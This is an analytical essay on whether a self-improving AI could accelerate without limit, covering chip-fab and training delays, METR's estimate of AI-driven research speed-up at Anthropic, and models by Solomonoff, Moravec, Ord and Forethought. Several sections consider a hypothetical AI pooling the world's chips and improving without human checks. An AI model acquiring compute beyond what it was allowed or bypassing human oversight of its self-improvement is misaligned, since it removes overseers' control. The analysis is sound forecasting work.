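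Robotic laboratories can provide more measurements. Insilico Medicine and its collaborators used an automated laboratory to test TNIK inhibition in ageing cells. A thousand such laboratories could test a thousand times as many molecules at once, but if each round of tests takes a month and depends on the results of the last, a year allows only 12 rounds.

The best hope for human trials is to measure something that changes early and predicts later outcomes. Trials already use lung capacity this way, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. Other signs appear sooner. The review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that levels of several proteins linked to scarring fell in the blood of patients who took rentosertib for 12 weeks. It also reports that another drug, bexotegrast, reduced the collagen signal on lung scans by 20% in 12 weeks and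 slowed the loss of lung capacity.

Bexotegrast also shows the risk of relying on such signs. In 2025 its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, ended a longer trial early because of an imbalance in disease-related adverse events between the drug and placebo groups. Researchers can trust an early sign only after long trials have shown that it predicts the outcome patients care about. Trials of later drugs for the same disease can then use that sign, but even a fast AI would have to wait for the first long trials to finish.

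### Why new chips take months and new factories take years

Physical delays also limit how fast a self-improving AI could get more computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three ways AI could improve AI. Better software has the shortest delay, since training a new leading model takes about three months. Better chip designs take many months to reach production, and new chip factories take years to build.

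A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory builds circuits layer by layer. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and typically spends three months or more in the factory. Most of these steps must happen in order, because each layer sits on the one below. A second factory doubles the number of wafers but doesn't finish any of them sooner. After leaving the factory, the chips still need packaging, memory and a place in a data centre.

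New factories take much longer. According to SemiWiki, C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said there are "no shortcuts" and that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity for it and ramping up production takes five to seven years.

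Higher spending has not removed this delay. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025 and raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. TrendForce reports that Wei expected the 2026 spending to add little to that year's output and only marginally more to 2027's. Growth in output in the meantime comes from earlier decisions. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five factories are starting to ramp up production on the company's newest process in 2026. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, three more factories, for the previous process, will start volume production between early 2027 and 2028.

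Some options are faster. TSMC is converting older equipment to make newer chips and trying to get more wafers out of its existing factories. A system with enough money or government support could also take over capacity that now makes other products. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones 22%. If all the smartphone capacity went to AI chips, their output might rise by about a third.

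Even that would take time to have much effect. If the extra chips began running after six months, and the world's stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold over the year, the stock would end the year about 13% larger than without them. This estimate is optimistic because memory and packaging would also have to expand by a third.

A better manufacturing process would not add much quickly either. TSMC plans volume production of its next major process, A14, for 2028, and expects it to use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. That would allow 33 to 43% more operations per unit of electricity. An AI could help engineers decide what to try, but they have to make test chips to find out how many work. If each test wafer takes three months and each round of tests builds on the last, they can complete only four rounds a year, however many versions they try in each.

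The chips also need buildings and electricity. Large data centres usually take a year or more to build, and a new power station or grid connection often takes several years. The first part of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, took only 122 days in 2024, because its builders used an existing factory building and brought in mobile gas turbines. That would be hard to repeat everywhere at once, because the supply of suitable buildings and spare turbines is limited.

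Most of these delays depend on current engineering, unlike the course of a lung disease. A very capable AI might design factories that robots could build in months, or a process with far fewer steps. Forethought expects AI developers to look for such improvements once the quicker gains from software run out. But somebody would have to build the first of those factories with today's machines and workers.

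At its recent pace, the stock of chips would grow by roughly a quarter in three months, about the time it takes to train a new model. Nearly all of the new chips would already be in production, storage or transit when the three months began. A self-improving AI could do almost nothing to increase their number in that time, so any faster progress would have to come from using the existing chips better.

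## Anthropic in 2026: how much AI has sped up AI research

Since October 2025, Anthropic has probably been improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI now helps with the research. This is the main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic gave it unusually deep access.

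If AI can double a company's pace of research using the chips the company already has, access to the rest of the world's chips might speed up research much more. How much more depends on whether researchers are short of ideas or of compute to test them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

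METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, described in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combines many tests into one scale so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

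The result depends a good deal on the method, and other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR settled on a factor of about 2 but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

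The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and doubling the rate of progress on these does not necessarily double it on less clearly defined work. Anthropic's models have little room left to improve on many of the tests.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

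*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

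Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company put the speed-up below a factor of 2 in a document published in August. In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

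METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence for one kind of work. In this small trial, participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial compared two models on one engineering task, so it can't show how much faster a whole research programme would go.

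### How much faster the researchers must be working

If total progress has doubled, the researchers' own work has probably sped up far more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

A model's capabilities depend on its algorithms and its training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must speed up by more than overall progress does. If better algorithms used to supply a share s of the growth in capabilities, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall rate. That is 3 times as fast if s is a half, and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds.

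Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for how many times as fast algorithms would have to improve to double the overall pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's figures give a value near the top of that range. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, while the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore supplied about 53% of the combined growth, and they would have to improve 2.9 times as fast to double the overall pace if compute growth stayed the same.

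Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal importance, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up if compute grows no faster than before. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

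A tenfold speed-up of this kind is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because it also shortens the steps that must happen in order. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". The post, written about an earlier model, describes even a fourfold acceleration as very unlikely. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the staff's figure of 12 is weak evidence.

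Some of the credit may belong to additional chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI then accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. The same split divides the 80% that METR attributes to AI into 44% for AI itself and 36% for compute.

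METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more research compute at a constant price. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, METR's 80% would fit the model only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Rental prices rose only about 30% in 2026, but taking chips from paying customers may cost a company much more than renting.

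The two accounts may differ mostly on how to assign credit. The extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made their code easy to write. According to Barlark, one researcher METR interviewed reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

### Small training runs and a large appetite for compute

Anthropic's training runs are smaller than most outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

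The 10^26 figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

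Kaplan's two statements are compatible because the final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. At 30% of their peak rate, the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic used in December 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. If half of them did research all year, as at OpenAI in 2025, they could complete 56 training runs of that size. Most of that capacity was therefore available for experiments, including ones that failed, and for running the AI systems that helped with them.

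A developer can get more from this compute by choosing its experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

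On tasks like these, better choices help about as much as having 2.3 times as many chips. The models' efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, it would take eight months to match the 6.7-fold gain a leading developer could get from using all of W. But a few small tasks can't show whether models will choose equally well when a single experiment takes weeks and thousands of chips. The doubling must also end once there are few wasted experiments left to eliminate.

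### Can thinking take the place of experiments?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If a company always chooses the cheapest mix of compute and labour for its research, its ratio of compute to labour rises by σ% when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. Labour here includes work done by AIs as well as by people.

A common formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) is

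F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective amount of research, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits F. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the kind of model that Cotra and Tadepalli use.

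Take γ = 0.5 and start with one unit each of compute and labour. Then suppose AI raises labour to 100 units while compute stays the same.

With σ = 2, r is 0.5, and F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² ≈ 30. Thinking can largely replace experiments, and more labour raises F without limit.

With σ = 0.5, r is −1, and F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. Infinite labour would raise F only to 2. When compute stays at one unit, this is Amdahl's formula with half the work serial.

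| Labour | Compute | F if σ = 2 | F if σ = 1 | F if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 250,500 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 40 | 26 | 12.6 |
| 670 | 6.7 | 203 | 67 | 13.3 |

In the fourth row, a system with abundant labour gets 6.7 times as much compute for experiments. F rises only 1.3-fold if thinking and compute are substitutes, but 6.3-fold if they are complements.

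### Two opposite answers from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI developers. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). For each observation, they estimated headcount, wages, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

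The first version of the model uses the formula unchanged. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and the companies greatly increased compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments near the scale of the best current models instead of raw compute. As models grew, each such experiment needed far more compute, so it became more expensive even though each operation became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity (σ) of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

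A hypothetical example shows how the same spending can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and a near-frontier experiment needs 100 times as many operations as before. The experiment now costs ten times as much, and the company responds by spending five times as much on compute per employee.

The company then has 50 times as much compute per employee, at a tenth of the price. This gives σ = log 50 / log 10 = 1.7, so the inputs look like substitutes. But it can run only half as many near-frontier experiments per employee, at ten times the price. This gives σ = log 2 / log 10 = 0.3, so the inputs look like complements. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers need raw computation or experiments close to full size.

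The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They took this ratio from a news report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. Because the ratio is fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, which makes the second estimate especially unreliable. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and the data end before AI did much of the work.

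Anthropic's experience in 2026 allows another rough estimate of σ. Suppose γ is 0.5, research compute grew no faster than before, and labour really became 12 times as productive. If algorithms then improved 2 to 3 times as fast, σ would be between about 0.55 and 0.85. Compute and labour would be complements, but the maximum speed-up from unlimited thinking could be anywhere from 2.3 to 50 times.

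If labour became only 5 times as productive and algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast, σ would be about 1.6, and the inputs would be substitutes. Accurately measuring how much AI speeds up researchers would therefore help more than making the formula more elaborate. The measurement would also have to separate out the effect of any extra research compute, which Anthropic hasn't published.

### Smaller experiments and better ideas

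Engineers who work several times faster can write and correct a test in hours instead of days. But O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that they still have to run the test, which takes chips, power and clean data. When writing code is no longer the slow step, more tests wait for the same machines. Better reasoning can rule out bad ideas before a test, but nobody can calculate from first principles how a change will affect a large neural network.

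Small tests can also mislead. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts method might improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who ran only the small test could easily reject a very useful idea.

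The larger test takes 100,000 times as much compute. If a leading developer used half of 6 million H100e for research, at 30% of their peak rate, it could do the computation for a 10^20 FLOP run in a tenth of a second. A 10^25 FLOP run would take the same chips about three hours, so the developer could do about 2,800 a year.

Davidson accepts that such cases slow progress from software alone. He thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, at close to the scale they currently use. Forethought argues more broadly that AI researchers could cope with the shortage of compute by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and finding algorithms that let each one use less compute.

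If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, a laboratory can run 1,000 tests with the computing power needed for one full-sized test. But human researchers already use small tests this way. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving of this kind doesn't change σ, so AI would have to become better than people at predicting large results from small ones.

The argument about better choices has stronger support, since *TasteVal* measured exactly this skill and found an advantage over human experts.

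At the rate of algorithmic progress Epoch AI estimates, an experiment that reaches a given level of capability needs a sixth as much compute a year later. Whitfill and Wu point out that the main training run benefits equally. If a developer uses the saving to train a more capable model with the same compute, an experiment at the new frontier needs as much compute as one did at the old frontier.

A developer can still run more near-frontier experiments if it gets more chips while training runs stay the same size. Anthropic seems to have been in this position in 2026. A developer whose research chips grew from 0.6 million to 3 million H100e could go from 56 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year to about 280. This weakens the case for assuming that near-frontier experiments will take ever more compute, at least while most new models stay below 10^26 FLOP.

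Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, doubts that more AI labour will have such large effects, even with enough compute. In *Lossy Self-Improvement* (2026) he accepts that AI will become central to developing new models. But he expects friction to grow as companies add agents, because the agents repeat each other's work and the tasks that are easy to automate are only part of research. Companies also have to divide scarce compute among competing teams. His objection is especially strong for pooled computing, which mainly adds agents that work in parallel.

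Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, raised a different doubt in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). Companies such as Intel already combine the intelligence of thousands of engineers with powerful computers to design better computers, and this has not led to an intelligence explosion. He argues that each further improvement in intelligence may be much harder than the last.

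Naam illustrates this by supposing that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself, so self-improvement would stall. Naam chose the square only as an example, and an AI that worked longer or used more compute could do better. Anthropic's recent acceleration shows that difficulty has not yet outpaced the help from AI, but it can't show whether it will later.

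### What W would change

Pooling the world's chips would provide more AI researchers and more compute for experiments. If both increased 6.7-fold, the CES formula would give 6.7 times as much effective research for any value of σ. The table shows this in its second and last rows.

The pace of discovery would rise by less if researchers duplicated each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising F to a power λ of at most 1. W would make research 6.7 times as fast if λ = 1, and 2.6 times as fast if λ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. With the more realistic multiplier of 3 for access to chips, research would be 3 times as fast if λ = 1 and 1.7 times as fast if λ = 0.5. Lambert's objections are a reason to expect a low λ, because an organisation with 50 million agents would duplicate far more work than Anthropic does.

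Naam's argument concerns what this research would achieve. If difficulty rose with the square of intelligence, 6.7 times as much effective effort would produce a mind only 2.6 times as intelligent as one developer's chips would produce.

In Forethought's view, better thinking can replace many experiments, so a system has less need for the rest of the world's chips. With pooled chips, the system would make gains sooner, but it could eventually make them on one developer's chips. Current evidence doesn't show that it could keep accelerating this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each one-point gain on the capabilities index has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. That figure would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though it has been rising.

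If experiments are the limit, pooling matters much more, because a system with plenty of AI labour would get almost the full 6.7-fold gain from the compute alone. After this one-time gain, it would have to make its experiments more informative or wait for new chips.

Even a system with all of W would have to wait for each experiment to finish. At 30% of peak, W could perform about 38,000 training runs a year, each of 10^25 FLOP, if it did nothing else. Suppose each run takes a day and the next round of ideas depends on the results. Each round could then test about 100 ideas on W, or 8 on a leading developer's research chips, but either way there would be only 365 rounds a year. A full-sized successor would take longer than a day to train.

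## Solomonoff's doubling computers: how the length of each round limits self-improvement

Self-improvement happens in rounds, because each system has to exist before it can build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If each round were much shorter than the one before, infinitely many rounds could fit into a few years. Ray Solomonoff, the mathematician who developed Solomonoff induction, described such a process in 1985.

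### Doublings that take half as long each time

In Ord's simplified version of the model, AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster and need two years to double computer speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The rounds add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

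Now suppose no round can be shorter than three months.

| Time | Speed with no shortest round | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The two versions are identical for 3.75 years. After that, the second grows 16-fold a year, which is still only exponential. The result depends heavily on the minimum round length. With a minimum of one month, speed at year five would be about 260,000 times the original, and with a minimum of one year it would be 16 times.

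Suppose a system pooled the world's chips at the start, giving it 6.7 times as many AI researchers, and this made research 6.7 times as fast. The first doubling would take under four months instead of two years, and every later one would take the minimum of three months. Once a system that had not pooled also reached that minimum, both would grow 16-fold a year, and the pooled system would stay about 2.7 years ahead.

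Solomonoff's own equations also include money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that human computer scientists were doubling the computing power a dollar buys every four years. He let c be the size of the research community, with the human one counted as 1, x the computing power per dollar, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

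d(ln x)/dt = Ac, with A = (ln 2)/4

Spending adds researchers, and a larger community makes computing cheaper, so the same spending then adds even more researchers. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes c infinite in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this happens after 4.6 years if R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes 21.5 years, less than five times as long.

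Solomonoff did not expect an actual infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and the assumption he doubted most was that computing costs could keep falling exponentially. But he thought 11 years of this growth could produce a scientific community at least 100 times as large as the human one.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than people can through speech. Today's teams of AI agents have had mixed results, which so far give little support to this idea.

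### When feedback outruns difficulty

Recent models of self-improvement mostly use one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a given set of chips can provide. Ord derives the equation from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. The exponent β, above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as A rises. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A, where C is the computing power it runs on. Substituting this gives

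dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β and k = δC^λ. Progress speeds up in percentage terms if λ is larger than β, which means that the extra AI labour more than makes up for the harder ideas.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and after two papers its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AIs. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

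| Papers needed for each doubling | r | Months per doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, … | 0.4 | 2, 3, 4.5, … | Growth slows down |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 1 | 2, 2, 2, … | Exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 1.4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | Infinite after 8 months |

Computing power affects k but not r, so pooling the world's chips would speed up the whole process without changing whether growth accelerates or slows down. With λ = 0.6, a guess that Forethought's researchers use, 6.7 times as many chips would make k about 3.1 times as large. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about four months, but growth would still slow down if r is below 1.

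In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined what separates the two outcomes. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite in finite time. He thought the assumption too optimistic, but when he weakened it so that speed grew only with the square of knowledge, speed still became infinite in finite time.

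Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any r above 1 leads to infinity in finite time, although it may take a long time. In his units, infinity comes at time 1 if r = 2, time 10 if r = 1.1 and time 100 if r = 1.01. He also found that the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) has a solution, x = exp(e^t − 1), that outgrows every exponential but is finite at every moment.

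### Ord's theorem

In all these equations, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real systems improve in steps. Ord therefore lets T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the gain from it, and proves that

A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

If the round lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total. If the round lengths have a finite sum but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and A grows without bound within that time.

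Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Suppose the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their lengths approach zero, but their sum is infinite, so A stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01, the sum is finite, and A becomes infinite even if it gains only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in successive rounds.

Any fixed minimum for the length of a round therefore rules out infinite growth in finite time, but still allows growth faster than exponential. The three-month version of Solomonoff's model became exponential only because each round at most doubled the speed. A system that improved by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on would be about 310 times as capable after a year, compared with about 3 times at a steady 10%.

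The gains may also stop. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, that a gain in one round doesn't guarantee another in the next. An agent can also get better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents.

Reaching infinity may be less dramatic than it sounds, depending on what is measured. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite once the system is 100% reliable on a set of tasks. Such a system may still be far from the best possible intelligence. Steady progress at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of human progress every year without ever becoming infinite.

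The theorem also limits what recent trends can show, because its conditions concern the whole future series of rounds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolas, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. A hyperbola becomes infinite at a definite date, but a good fit to past data doesn't show that progress will follow the curve that far.

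Ord suggests requiring developers to report their generation times. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three measurements: AI's share of the research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute.

### What sets the shortest round

A round of self-improvement can already take only seconds if the AI just rewrites its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A round takes months if it involves designing a better pre-training method, and could take decades if it involves developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Ord expects the shortest rounds to quickly stop producing improvements if the model itself stays the same.

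Training a new model takes about three months for a leading system, according to Forethought's work from 2025. Eth and Davidson argue that developers choose this length and could shorten it. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a developer can use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. They argue that if every run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero.

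In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much this trade delays acceleration. Suppose software has to double five times before research becomes twice as fast. For whole rounds to become twice as fast, training time must also halve, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

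The delay is larger if AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In Davidson's spreadsheet model, one typical case reaches infinity after 5 months if no retraining is needed. It takes 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if that run lasts 100 days.

These estimates assume that training can keep getting shorter, but a run's updates have to happen in order. Halving a run's compute reduces the minimum number of updates by only about a sixth, according to the formulas used earlier for a training run on all the world's chips. Better algorithms might need fewer updates, but nobody has shown that they could reduce the number towards zero.

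Training may already take much less time than the longest step. A leading developer using all its chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, in about two days. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take it about ten weeks, which W could shorten to two weeks if we ignore the losses from spreading the work over many sites.

Experiments and testing lengthen each round. In a made-up example, each successor needs five day-long experiments run one after another, one training run of 10^28 FLOP and a week of tests.

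| | One leading developer | W | W, if training took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Training | 68 days | 13 days | 0 days |
| Testing | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Whole round | 80 days | 25 days | 12 days |
| Rounds per year | 4.6 | 14.6 | 30 |

Pooling allows about three times as many rounds a year here. Better algorithms can also shorten some experiments, since a test that needs less compute can finish sooner. In practice the steps also overlap, because researchers can look for the next improvement while a model trains.

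Testing is partly a choice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on capability limits and cross each one only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In his reply, Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If people have to understand each system before it builds the next, that could easily take longer than the training.

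### Three years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate how fast software might improve if nobody imposed such pauses. Their simulation begins once AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's computing power stays constant, that no human checks slow progress, and that labour can partly replace experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.

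Their forecast measures progress against the recent overall pace, and they think compute and software contributed equally to that pace. Three years of overall progress is therefore equivalent to six years of software progress at the recent pace.

| Total progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

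The probabilities come from many simulations with different values for four uncertain numbers.

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research pace per doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

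The returns are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. This measure differs from the exponent r, but progress accelerates only when the value is above 1 in both cases. In the simulations, returns decline as software approaches its limits.

With every number at its median, software at first doubles every 11 days. Feedback shortens this to 10 days after about eight doublings, and then the falling returns slow progress. By the end of the year software has doubled about 26 times, which counts as 6.5 years of software progress or just over 3 years of overall progress. Almost all of the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, to which the feedback loop adds at most a sixth.

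The evidence for accelerating returns is thin. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. They double it because better training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after pre-training. They then lower it to 1.2 in three steps, because compute for experiments would stop growing, researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, and returns tend to worsen over time. Each adjustment is a judgement, and a slightly larger reduction at any step would bring the result below 1.

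Doublings every ten days would also be hard to achieve if training runs are long. In a variant where training time halves whenever research becomes twice as fast, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes. But this variant has no minimum training time, so it doesn't cover the case where training can't get any shorter.

### How much room is left

Even a process with very short rounds has to stop eventually. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, before reaching physical limits, software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), chip technology by about 6, and chip production on Earth by about 5.

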